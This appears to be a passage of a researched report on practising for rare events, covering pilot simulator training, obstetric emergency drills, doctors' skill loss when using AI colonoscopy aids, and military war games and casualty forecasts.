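Pilots might handle surprises better if their practice were less predictable. A Dutch experiment tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-engined propeller aircraft, which most of them did not normally fly. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs with either an engine failure or a rudder failure, and spent about half an hour at the controls.

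Instructors told ten pilots beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and these pilots repeated each exercise before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and learned what it was after their first attempt. The researchers also mixed up this second group's exercises and varied the wind, the timing of the failure and the side on which it occurred.

The main test then took place at a different airport. One engine gradually lost more than half its power during take-off, and later the rudder became much less effective. The aircraft tended to turn and roll because one side had more thrust than the other. Below about 80 knots, the controls could not counteract this if the good engine was at high power. The pilots therefore had to land fast, or descend steeply with little power. They had practised handling uneven thrust but not this landing.

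| | Varied practice | Scripted practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots (lower was safer) | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to identify the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Average time to identify an unrelated airspeed fault | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |

The groups were small, but by Fisher's exact test, a difference in landings this large would arise by chance about once in 180 experiments. The pilots with varied practice were no faster at spotting the engine failure, but they handled it better, apparently because they understood how thrust, speed and the controls affected each other. Three pilots in the scripted group responded to losing control by adding power, which made the problem worse.

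The last row of the table, which matters most for rare events, shows how both groups handled a faulty airspeed indicator, a problem unrelated to uneven thrust, just before the main test. The pilots with varied practice identified it somewhat sooner on average, but the difference could easily have been chance. The researchers had expected no difference and included this test to check that the groups were equally good to begin with. The result also suggests that varied practice taught the pilots one class of problem thoroughly, without making them much better at dealing with surprises in general. A larger experiment might still find a small general benefit.

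The main test came soon after the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage would last until a pilot's next training session. The researchers also moved three pilots into the scripted group to balance experience, so the assignment was not fully random. Two of them were instructors and the third had extensive experience of similar aircraft, so if anything, moving them should have made the difference between the groups smaller.

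### What regulators changed

After the 2009 crash, Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session that included loss of airspeed in cruise, flying by hand at high altitude and a stall warning. The BEA recommended that European regulators make surprise part of training.

Regulators have since made two main changes. Upset prevention and recovery training teaches pilots to avoid, recognise and escape from stalls and dangerous angles. The FAA issued guidance on it in 2015, and since 2019 US airlines have had to include full stalls and loss of reliable airspeed in simulator training. In evidence-based training, for which the International Civil Aviation Organization published a manual in 2013, airlines use data from accidents, incidents and ordinary flights to choose exercises, rather than repeating a fixed list of failures. They also assess general abilities such as decision making.

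There is some evidence that pilots can learn to manage the shock itself. EASA, the European aviation regulator, published an experiment in which airline pilots learned a technique for dealing with startle. They became better at gathering information after an unexpected event, and the training was short enough to fit into an airline's schedule. The experiment measured pilots' behavior in a simulator, so it can't show how many accidents the technique would prevent.

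Accident statistics can't yet settle that either. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 per million in a recent five-year period. Most of that fall came before the new training, and much of it must be due to better aircraft, engines and air traffic control. An airline with 350,000 flights a year, about the size of Air France when the BEA wrote its report, would expect one fatal accident in about 20 years at the recent rate. If better training halved the rate, the airline would expect one in about 40 years, and its managers probably couldn't detect the difference within their careers. Data from many airlines would reveal a change sooner, but researchers would still have to separate the effect of training from the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

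### Where simulators mislead

Simulators are least accurate in full stalls like the one that brought down Air France 447. The BEA found that the simulators of the time had no flight data for these stalls and did not reproduce the heavy shaking that accompanies them. They also gave no sign when a pilot had flown outside the range that engineers had tested. A pilot could therefore learn a recovery that worked in the simulator but might fail in the air, and the instructor would not know.

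Newer simulators include models of a full stall. But flight 447 met the air at an angle of about 40 degrees, and engineers have few measurements of airliners at such angles, so they have to estimate the rest. Even with more data, simulators couldn't reproduce the forces the pilots felt. When the co-pilot pulled up, he and his colleague briefly felt up to 1.6 times their normal weight. A cabin on a platform can tilt and jolt the people inside, but it can't keep them that heavy for more than a moment.

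It is also hard to surprise pilots in a simulator. They know that something is likely to go wrong in the next hour, whereas in cruise at night they have good reason to expect an uneventful flight. Air France and Airbus managers told the BEA that trainees soon find out which scenarios are in use and prepare for them. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used extra surprising scenarios to compensate for an expected difficulty in surprising enough pilots.

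Training based on a past accident can become scripted, as Hawley and colleagues warned about the Patriot shootdowns. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator study whose high-altitude scenario closely resembled the start of the Air France 447 accident, with iced probes, loss of the autopilot and a brief stall warning. If airlines repeated this scenario every year, pilots would develop routine rather than adaptive expertise.

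### Designing drills for rarer events

Bainbridge had already noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and concluded that trainers should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. A simulated fault can still surprise the trainee if only the trainer knows it is coming. She also thought it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

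A missile warning crew could train this way with a small set of faults like those of 1979 and 1980. Trainers would vary the timing of the faults and combine them without announcing them, sometimes during a simulated attack. If the Dutch result for pilots also holds for warning crews, the crews should get better at handling new combinations of these faults. The result gives much less reason to expect that they would cope with a kind of attack that nobody had thought to include.

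Trainers would also need to grade such drills carefully. During practice, the Dutch pilots given varied exercises took longer to identify failures than those given scripted ones, so an instructor comparing the groups at that stage would probably have picked the wrong method. A commander who rewards fast, faultless drills will tend to get scripted ones. It would be better to judge the training by an unannounced test on a problem the crew has not practised, and to retire that problem afterwards.

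## Hospital teams, emergency drills and skill loss under AI assistance

Many hospital emergencies are rare for each doctor or midwife but happen every day somewhere in a large country, so researchers can compare how patients fare before and after staff take part in drills. Fatal airline crashes are now so rare that one airline could hardly tell whether better simulator training had prevented any, and nobody can make such a comparison for missile warning crews.

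### When a baby's shoulder is stuck

In shoulder dystocia, the baby's head is born but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pubic bone. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* describes how staff must call for help at once and try to free the shoulder, for example by bending the mother's legs back, pressing above her pubic bone, turning the baby's shoulders or delivering the rear arm first. Delay can kill the baby, and pulling too hard on the head can injure the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm.

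Shoulder dystocia happens in perhaps 2 to 3% of births, according to *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury*, and known risk factors such as diabetes or a large baby predict it poorly. Hospitals therefore can't reserve these births for specialists.

In 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, introduced a one-day course on emergencies in labour, which midwives, obstetricians and other staff took together. It included 30 minutes of practice on shoulder dystocia. The course grew into a package called PROMPT, which hospitals in several countries now use. The Hospitalist's *How simulation can train, and refresh, physicians for critical OB events* describes a mannequin with strain gauges on its collarbones that some of the Southmead researchers helped develop. The mannequin can show trainees how hard they pulled, which is process feedback that a real birth doesn't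 provide.

Draycott, Crofts and colleagues (2008), in *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training*, compared the four years before the training course with four years after it began. Injuries fell from 9.3% of shoulder dystocia cases to 2.3%. Crofts, Lenguerrand and colleagues (2016), in *Prevention of brachial plexus injury*, added a third period, about a decade after the course began. They reported brachial plexus injuries in 7.4% of cases in the first period, so the 9.3% in the 2008 paper probably included other injuries, such as broken bones.

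| | 1996–99 (before) | 2001–04 | 2009–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases of shoulder dystocia | 324 | 262 | 562 |
| Cases in which staff used a recognised manoeuvre | 46% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Babies with a brachial plexus injury | 24 (7.4%) | 6 (2.3%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Injuries per 1,000 births | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first column shows why staff had learned so little from experience alone. They used a recognised manoeuvre in fewer than half of the cases, yet 300 of the 324 babies had no brachial plexus injury, so poor technique usually did not lead to one. A midwife who attended 40 births a year (an invented figure) would have seen a stuck shoulder about every 15 months, but a brachial plexus injury only about once in 17 years.

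The last row is a check on the row above it. Staff recorded shoulder dystocia in 2.0% of births in the first two periods and 3.3% in the third, calculated from the birth numbers in Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025), *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*. Trained staff may have started to record milder cases, which would lower the percentage of cases with an injury without preventing any injuries. Counting injuries per 1,000 births avoids this problem, and by that measure they fell by about 70% after the drills began and then stayed almost level. Keeping the improvement for a decade is still impressive, since staff change and skills fade.

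None of the 562 babies in the last period had an injury that lasted more than a year. By the same calculation as for exercises without a failure, this supports the claim that the rate of such injuries is below about 1 in 188 cases. One hospital saw this many cases in four years, which is more than a single midwife could see in a career.

But Southmead had no comparison group, and other things changed over those 16 years. 2 Minute Medicine's *Improved shoulder dystocia management and outcomes after training* reports a higher caesarean rate after training, which may have removed some of the most difficult births from the count.

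Other hospitals have reported similar falls, which are open to similar doubts. In Helsinki, permanent injuries fell from 43.5% of shoulder dystocia cases to 6.0%, according to MDedge. The first figure is so high that staff had probably been recording shoulder dystocia mainly when the baby was injured. *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* (Saylor, Dria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Texas hospital where injuries fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of deliveries, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.097). That hospital started its drills because injuries had been rising, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one even without training.

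### The Scottish trial

Enthusiastic hospitals might have improved even without the course. To find out whether PROMPT worked elsewhere, researchers ran a randomised trial called THISTLE in 12 Scottish maternity units. Under the trial's protocol, *THISTLE*, they offered every unit the training but randomly assigned four to start first, four to start six months later, and four to start six months after that. The units still waiting served as a comparison, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from changes that affected all of Scotland.

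Each unit sent four people on a two-day course, and those four were meant to train all their colleagues within a year. The main outcome was the share of full-term babies with an Apgar score below 7 at five minutes after birth. The score rates a baby's condition from 0 to 10, using signs such as breathing and heart rate.

*Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*, by Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, reports results for 87,204 births. The rate of low scores rose from 1.32% before training to 1.59% after it, so Papageorgiou and colleagues list the trial among those with worse outcomes. But the rise may have been unrelated to the training. After adjusting for the trend over time, the researchers estimated that training lowered the odds of a low score by 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% lower to 1% higher.

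Some units started early or late, and two never started. When the researchers used the actual starting dates, the estimated effect disappeared (odds 1% higher, with an interval from 16% lower to 22% higher). This analysis is closer to what happened but loses some of the protection of randomisation, because units that kept to the schedule may have differed from those that did not.

Both analyses leave room for a small benefit but rule out one as large as Southmead's, where the rate of low scores fell from 0.86% to 0.44%. Draycott and Crofts were among the trial's authors, so researchers' scepticism is unlikely to explain the disappointing result.

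### Why the results differ

The course varied between the Scottish units. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that several left out shoulder dystocia, and that probably none trained 90 to 95% of their staff, as more successful hospitals had. Southmead's staff had designed their own course and kept running it, whereas the Scottish trainers had two days of preparation, then telephone and email support. Staff time was another obstacle. At Southmead, releasing staff from their normal work accounted for about 89% of the programme's cost.

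Some evidence also supports training whole teams together. In one study, 19 teams of six handled a simulated case of eclampsia, a dangerous seizure in pregnancy. The teams that gave the right drug quickly had named the emergency sooner and confirmed instructions aloud more often. A team's speed was not clearly related to its members' scores on knowledge tests, so training each person well may not be enough to make a team fast.

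These explanations are plausible, but they came after the trial had failed to find a benefit. A Cochrane review summarised by Papageorgiou and colleagues tested several of them. It covered 11 randomised trials of interactive training for hospital emergencies, with about 2,000 staff and more than 300,000 patients. Training seemed to make little or no difference to survival, though the evidence was weak. The results did not consistently depend on where the training took place, how many staff took part, whether professions trained together, or the style of leadership.

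The choice of outcome may matter more. Low Apgar scores have many causes, and shoulder dystocia affects only a few births in a hundred, so even a perfect drill for it would barely change the overall rate of low scores. Brachial plexus injuries are much more closely tied to what the staff practised. If half of the Scottish births had come before training and half after, Southmead's rates would imply about 66 of these injuries before training and 20 after. A trial of that size could probably have detected such a fall. But the routine hospital records planned for use in *The thistle study* already included Apgar scores.

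A Dutch randomised trial of team training supports this explanation. Injuries to babies from shoulder dystocia halved, although the confidence interval ran from a 75% reduction to almost no reduction. The trained teams also gave more large blood transfusions and did more major procedures for heavy bleeding. The researchers thought the training had encouraged this, but someone counting such procedures as bad outcomes would have concluded that the training did harm. Their model also suggested that the benefits faded after about three months, so hospitals would need frequent refresher training.

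Better performance in a drill does not guarantee better care. *Impact of a long-term mentorship program for childbirth providers* reports a trial that randomly assigned childbirth facilities to such a programme. Staff with mentors performed 79% of the steps correctly in a simulated newborn resuscitation, compared with 70% for staff without mentors, but they were not significantly better at managing real complications.

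The evidence gives good reason to practise shoulder dystocia often with a whole team, but much less reason to expect that a general emergency course will improve babies' health across a country. A missile warning centre that adopted such a course would see only simulator scores, so it would not know which of these results it had reproduced.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

Drills are meant to build skills that people seldom use. AI may weaken skills that people used to practise every day, because it takes over the task. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators in 1983, and it can now be measured in colonoscopy.

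In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the system was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while doctors got used to the system.

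| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

However, the doctors were also much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose by 74%. These patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Tired or hurried doctors may also have looked less carefully, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

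The last row of the table adds to this doubt. An earlier trial had found that the same AI system raised detection by about a fifth, yet in Poland the rate with AI on was lower than before the system was introduced. Something may have reduced detection whether or not the AI was on. Deskilling could still be part of the cause, since a doctor who has become less attentive may find less even with the AI's help.

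The effect on patients is also unclear. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same before and after.

Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors might reasonably shift their effort to other parts of the examination once a machine handles detection. They wrote that this becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills people need when the machine fails or misleads them.

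### Later studies have not confirmed the loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

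| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a loss only slightly smaller than the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Any loss of skill may fade once doctors have to search for themselves again. If so, it would be less of a concern when a machine is removed permanently, but it would still matter when one fails suddenly.

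A three-year Japanese study came closer to the Polish situation, because one hospital had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched patients and found no decline in adenoma detection during examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the study covered a single hospital and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI.

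Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that in the same data doctors had found invasive cancer in 31 patients without AI but in only 16 with it. They suggested that the marks on the screen might have distracted doctors towards trivial growths. The Japanese researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small. They added that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to have overlooked many, and that the two groups of patients probably differed. A difference between the groups seems the likelier explanation, but only longer follow-up can show whether doctors missed cancers.

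The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak, but the question remains open. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

### Practising without the machine

To counter skill loss, Van de Sande and colleagues recommend switching the AI off now and then, either during routine work or in simulation, and advise hospitals to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Another letter recommends sessions without AI for trainees. No published trial seems to have tested whether such sessions preserve skill.

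The existing studies provide only limited evidence on whether unaided practice preserves skill. After the Polish doctors began using AI, they still did 47% of their examinations without it. If the fall in detection was a loss of skill, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. Doctors in Japan also divided their work between rooms with and without AI, and detection did not fall. Neither study had a group that used AI all the time, so we can't tell from them what effect the unaided work had.

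A trial could randomly assign doctors to use AI every day, nine days in ten, or every other day, then test all of them without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in performance like the one in the Polish study, the trial would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group, and more if performance varies greatly between doctors.

### Pooling rare events

The same calculation shows why doctors can't discover such a loss alone. At the busier pace of early 2022, each Polish doctor did about 73 examinations in three months. At that rate, a doctor would need nearly three years of results from before AI was introduced, and nearly three years of unaided results afterward, to have a good chance of noticing a 6-point fall. The 19 doctors together produced almost that many results in six months.

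Pooling results across hospitals works for births too. Southmead's first comparison covered about 16,000 births before training and 13,000 after. A hospital with 1,000 births a year would need 29 years to record that many births, while 16 such hospitals could do it in about two. Each team could then learn from the combined results, even though its own would have taught it little.

Large health systems can also run experiments. The US Veterans Affairs health system randomly chose 42 sites to receive an AI colonoscopy system and compared them with 97 others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with the system and fell slightly at the others. The study did not test how doctors who had used the system performed without it, and its first author, Jason Dominitz,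 regards deskilling as an open question.

The system is now available throughout these hospitals, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. Switching it off for a random 1% of them would provide 2,400 unaided examinations a year, more than the Polish study had in total. If AI raises detection by about 4 percentage points, doctors would miss adenomas in roughly 100 patients a year whose adenomas they would have found with it. Hospitals would have to weigh that harm against the risk of not knowing how well their doctors perform when the system fails.

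Pooled results are reliable only if hospitals define the emergency in the same way. Before its training began, the Hannover Medical School in Germany recorded shoulder dystocia in 0.27% of births, compared with 2.0% at Southmead. The true rates are unlikely to differ that much, so the two hospitals were probably using different definitions. An average can also hide a weak team. Scottish units that had high rates of low Apgar scores before the trial still had high rates during it.

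Missile warning crews can't pool experience of attacks, because none of them has seen one, but they could pool records of equipment faults. If five centres each had the two or three faults a year that NORAD staff estimated, and shared complete records, each crew could study 10 to 15 real faults a year. Secrecy would make sharing difficult between countries, though less so between the command posts of one country.

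## War games and combat models as practice for force planning

Force planners have even less experience to draw on than missile warning crews, since the war that would test their choices may be decades away. Armed forces therefore simulate such wars with war games and combat models. In a war game, players make decisions for each side and deal with the consequences. A combat model is a set of equations or a computer program that calculates results such as losses and ground gained, with or without decisions from players.

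### From a game to a budget

GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of war gaming in the US Department of Defense, describes how a game usually runs. A sponsor with a problem asks a war college, research centre or contractor to design the game. The designers write a scenario that sets out who is fighting, where, when and with which forces. One team commands American forces (Blue) and another commands the enemy (Red). After each move, a panel of experts decides what happened, or the staff look up the result in a table of probabilities. The person who writes that table therefore decides in advance much of what the players will learn.

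The sponsor then uses the results as it sees fit, often alongside exercises and computer modelling. In May 2022 the Navy held a game about supplying its forces in a Pacific war, with over 200 players from more than 40 organisations. The Navy found that the most useful investments gave commanders flexibility, and that many of these were fairly cheap. It planned to use the results when allocating resources. The Marine Corps cites war games among the evidence for Force Design 2030, a ten-year plan that cuts some types of unit and reduces the total number of marines.

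Officials told GAO that games are not predictive and that no single game should justify a major decision. But the military's own planning guidance says that games and experiments "provide evidentiary basis for investment decisions". Yuna Wong of the Institute for Defense Analyses, quoted in Seapower (2023), takes the strictest view, that games "can't prove anything and they can't validate anything". A game can still give planners a good reason to investigate a problem. If Blue runs out of fuel on the third day, they should check the fuel plan, even though the game doesn't show how likely the shortage is.

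### Why wars teach planners so little

Forecasts from war games are hard to check against real wars. If deterrence works, there is no war to compare with the forecast. If a war happens, the forces rarely match those in the game, because both sides will have bought new weapons since it was played.

Suppose two models forecast casualties and one comes closer in every war. Luck alone would produce five wins in a row once in 32 times, so five wars would be reasonable evidence that this model is better. With one major war every fifteen years, the fifth would come 60 years after the first, and planners would probably have replaced both models by then.

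### The Naval War College games, 1919 to 1941

Between the world wars, officers studying at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, repeatedly played war games against Japan. A Hoover Institution essay describes how they began with tactical manoeuvres and worked up to whole campaigns. The early games replayed historical battles or set the American fleet against the British. Later ones followed War Plan Orange, the Navy's plan for defeating Japan. The faculty ran the games, using rules that contained the latest estimates of what each side's ships and weapons could do. Students made the decisions and could challenge the rules.

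Many naval officers had expected to cross the Pacific quickly and settle the war in one great battle. In the games, a fleet that tried this could arrive short of fuel, with damaged ships and no friendly dockyard within thousands of miles. Players learned that they would have to capture island bases on the way. The games also pushed the Navy to invest in aircraft carriers and forces that could land on a defended shore. Many students first thought about how aircraft or submarines would affect a naval campaign while playing a game.

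Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, told students at the college in 1960 that officers had played the war there so often that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". People often quote this as proof that the games worked. Navy Matters' *War Games* (2013) gives a longer version that makes an exception for kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships.

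Nimitz was speaking from memory, fifteen years after the war, to an audience at the college he was praising. But he had praised it before the war too, telling students there on 2 December 1941 that its graduates were "indispensable to the National Defense". Five days later, Japanese carriers surprised the fleet at Pearl Harbor. According to a U.S. Navy history, American carriers had achieved surprise in mock attacks on Pearl Harbor in at least four major fleet exercises in the 1920s and 1930s. From these exercises, officers could know that an attack was possible, but they could still fail to expect it that morning.

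Besides kamikazes, the games omitted the true range of Japanese torpedoes, which was much longer than American officers believed. Players could not have learned it from rules that used American estimates. In August 1942, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied cruisers in a night battle off Savo Island, using tactics and weapons that the Americans had underrated.

Nimitz's praise is weak as a claim about forecasting, because after that many games, something resembling almost any event will have turned up in one of them. To test the claim, a historian would need a list of what the players thought likely before the war, including events that never happened. His praise is more believable as a claim about education. The Hoover essay argues that the games had their influence through the officers who played them, more than through any particular decision they changed in Washington. But most of the senior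 commanders had attended the college, so there was no good comparison group of officers who had not played.

### How many Americans would the Gulf War cost?

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, generals and scholars tried to predict how many Americans would be killed or wounded in a war to drive it out. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) compares the best-known forecasts. The institute has a stake in the comparison because its founder, the retired colonel Trevor Dupuy, made one of them. The toll was 148 killed in battle and 467 wounded, or 615 in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *American War and Military Operations Casualties* (2020). Some other counts are about 100 lower.

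| Forecaster | Main method | Forecast of US casualties | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army personnel planners | Official planning methods | 20,000 in five days | 33 |
| Barry Posen | Losses in earlier wars | 4,000 to 10,000 | 7 to 16 |
| Joshua Epstein | Combat model | 3,000 to 16,000 | 5 to 26 |
| Trevor Dupuy | Combat model built on past battles | 3,337 | 5 |
| John Mearsheimer | Judgment of the two armies' quality | Under 1,000 killed | Under 7 (killed only) |

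*Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020) examines how the US Third Army, which planned the ground campaign, made its estimates. Its staff combined computer games with tables in Army manuals. One table gave a division's daily battle losses as a percentage of its strength. A division attacking a fortified zone would lose 6.3% on the first day and 3.2% on each later day.

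For a division of 15,000 people (an invented figure), that comes to 2,865 in five days. Seven such divisions would lose about 20,000, close to the official forecast, though the planners may have reached theirs another way. This calculation would give the same result for any enemy. The other tables included the size and equipment of enemy units but not how well they fought, so an Iraqi division with Soviet tanks counted as much as a Soviet one.

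Dupuy's model drew on 752 engagements between divisions and was meant to allow for training, leadership and morale. Anderson concludes that a method like this would have served the Army better, and Dupuy's forecast was much closer than the official one. After the war, Dupuy recalculated the estimate for a five-day campaign and got 540 casualties. The apparent accuracy of that figure is weaker evidence for his model because the length of the war was one of the things he had been trying to predict. In December 1990 he had told Congress to expect no more than 2,000 casualties, so his revised forecast in January was further from the truth.

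Mearsheimer, who used no mathematical model, correctly predicted a victory within a week and fewer than 1,000 American dead. The ground fighting lasted 100 hours. But an upper limit is easier to get right than a single figure, and one war is too little evidence to tell whether judgment is more accurate than calculation.

None of the forecasters expected the six weeks of bombing that came before the ground attack. The earliest official estimates probably also assumed a frontal assault by a single Army corps and a force of marines. Comparing those estimates with the result is partly unfair, because the fear of heavy losses they raised helped persuade the government to send a second corps and go around the Iraqi defences instead. But the Army's personnel planners were still forecasting 20,000 casualties in mid-February, long after the plan had changed.

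Some of the error was deliberate caution. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Was Ready for 20,000 Casualties--Schwarzkopf* (1991) reports that General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the war, told the Senate that 20,000 had been a worst case. His forces had 18,000 hospital beds ready. According to Anderson, he expected 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. It made sense to prepare for more than he expected, because a shortage of beds would lead to deaths, while a surplus would only waste money. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* adds that scholars' forecasts were useful despite being too high, because nearly all correctly predicted a short war with far fewer losses than in Korea or Vietnam.

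Experts disagreed about the lesson even after they knew the result. Biddle (1996) argues in *Victory Misunderstood* that losses were so low because Iraqi mistakes gave new American weapons ideal targets. Without those mistakes, he thinks, casualties would have reached or exceeded the forecasts. The political scientist Daryl Press replied that either better weapons or better skill would have been enough. The disagreement matters for budgets because, if Biddle is right, an army that cuts training to buy weapons could do badly against a more skilful enemy.

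Biddle tested his theory by simulating one of the tank battles on a computer. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), he reports that American losses rose about tenfold when he removed the advanced technology but kept the difference in skill. This is useful evidence, but it comes from another combat model and can't be checked against a real battle.

### Ukraine in 2022

American intelligence correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but officials misjudged the war that followed. According to press reports, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told members of Congress in early February 2022 that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. He reportedly estimated that 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers would be killed. Kyiv held, and Russian troops withdrew from the area around it after about five weeks. In December 2024, with the war still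 going on, President Zelensky said that 43,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died.

Many experts had overrated Russia's ability to supply and coordinate its modernised army and had doubted that Ukrainians would fight hard. Scott Berrier, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong.

In both wars, forecasters gave too much weight to equipment, which is easy to count, and too little to skill and morale. The same mistake made the casualty forecasts too high for Iraq and too low for Ukraine, so planners can't fix it by raising or lowering every estimate. But the expectations about Kyiv were largely intelligence judgments, and the public record does not show how much combat models contributed to them.

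### "A base of sand"

Shortly before the ground attack on Iraq, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) warned in *The Base of Sand Problem* that many of the military's combat models had weak foundations. Both had worked on such models. They complained that the Department of Defense was spending heavily on faster computers and networked games while taking little interest in whether the models were right.

An organisation might accept a new combat model without comparing it with a real battle. For example, it might check only that the model gives the same answers as the old one, but faster, or that the results agree with its most senior officer's impressions. It might also favour a model that makes the organisation's own weapons look effective.

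Officers also learned false lessons from the models. Some large exercises divided the map into hexagons and gave each one the average terrain of its area, so officers concluded that armies could not cross some ground that was in fact passable. They also came to believe that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models underestimated the effects of surprise and speed. The players received quick, clear feedback, but it reflected the model's rules, which did not always match real war.

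In 1989, NATO wanted to know how few divisions it could keep and still defend its front. Analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45, and the presenters did not at first mention the disagreement. Depending on which analyst it asked, a government could have justified either keeping its forces or cutting them deeply. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces, most analysts' models dealt almost entirely with American defence.

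Better data would help only up to a point. Davis and Blumenthal note that the raw ratio of forces has historically had no relation to who won. The results of past battles make sense once a model includes terrain, preparation and fighting skill. But some of these values may be unknown before a war, so a model that explains past battles well can still predict the next one badly.

They proposed a new office to sponsor historical research, experiments and published comparisons of rival models. They did not want it to certify models as valid, because they thought war too uncertain for that. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) notes that John Stockfisch, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, had called in 1975 for a major shift of talent from building models to testing them. The argument continues. According to the Dupuy Institute, three modellers published a partial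 rebuttal of the article in 2018.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

A player sometimes finds a weakness that the planners have missed, and the organisers then have to decide what to do about it. *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the largest joint experiment the United States had conducted, with more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations. The US Joint Forces Command used a mixture of real and simulated forces to assess new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the Red side.

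Early in the game, he struck first against a fleet of 16 American warships and amphibious vessels, according to OODA Loop. He used missiles and small boats, and the simulation counted all 16 as sunk. The organisers brought the ships back and restarted the game.

They then restricted what Red could do. Van Riper said they barred him from using certain weapons and his own tactics, and ordered Red to reveal where some of its units were. His *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) describes limits on Red's freedom that could affect how people judged the new concepts. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained free play so that Blue would win. Blue still did not achieve all its goals.

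The organisers' defence was that thousands of real troops had exercises to complete. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Blue's loss on the first day was little reason to waste the remaining days. The final report called the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". John Carman, a spokesman for the command quoted in the encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*, said that the game had properly validated all the major concepts.

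The restart was reasonable because it gave the troops more practice. Carman's claim was unreasonable because an idea can't be properly tested against an enemy who has to hold back. Van Riper's first attack doesn't prove that a real one would have worked, since the simulation's rules determined how many missiles hit. The organisers could have recorded the attack as a finding, tested the fleet's defences against that kind of raid, and called the rest of the event training.

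### What GAO found in 2023

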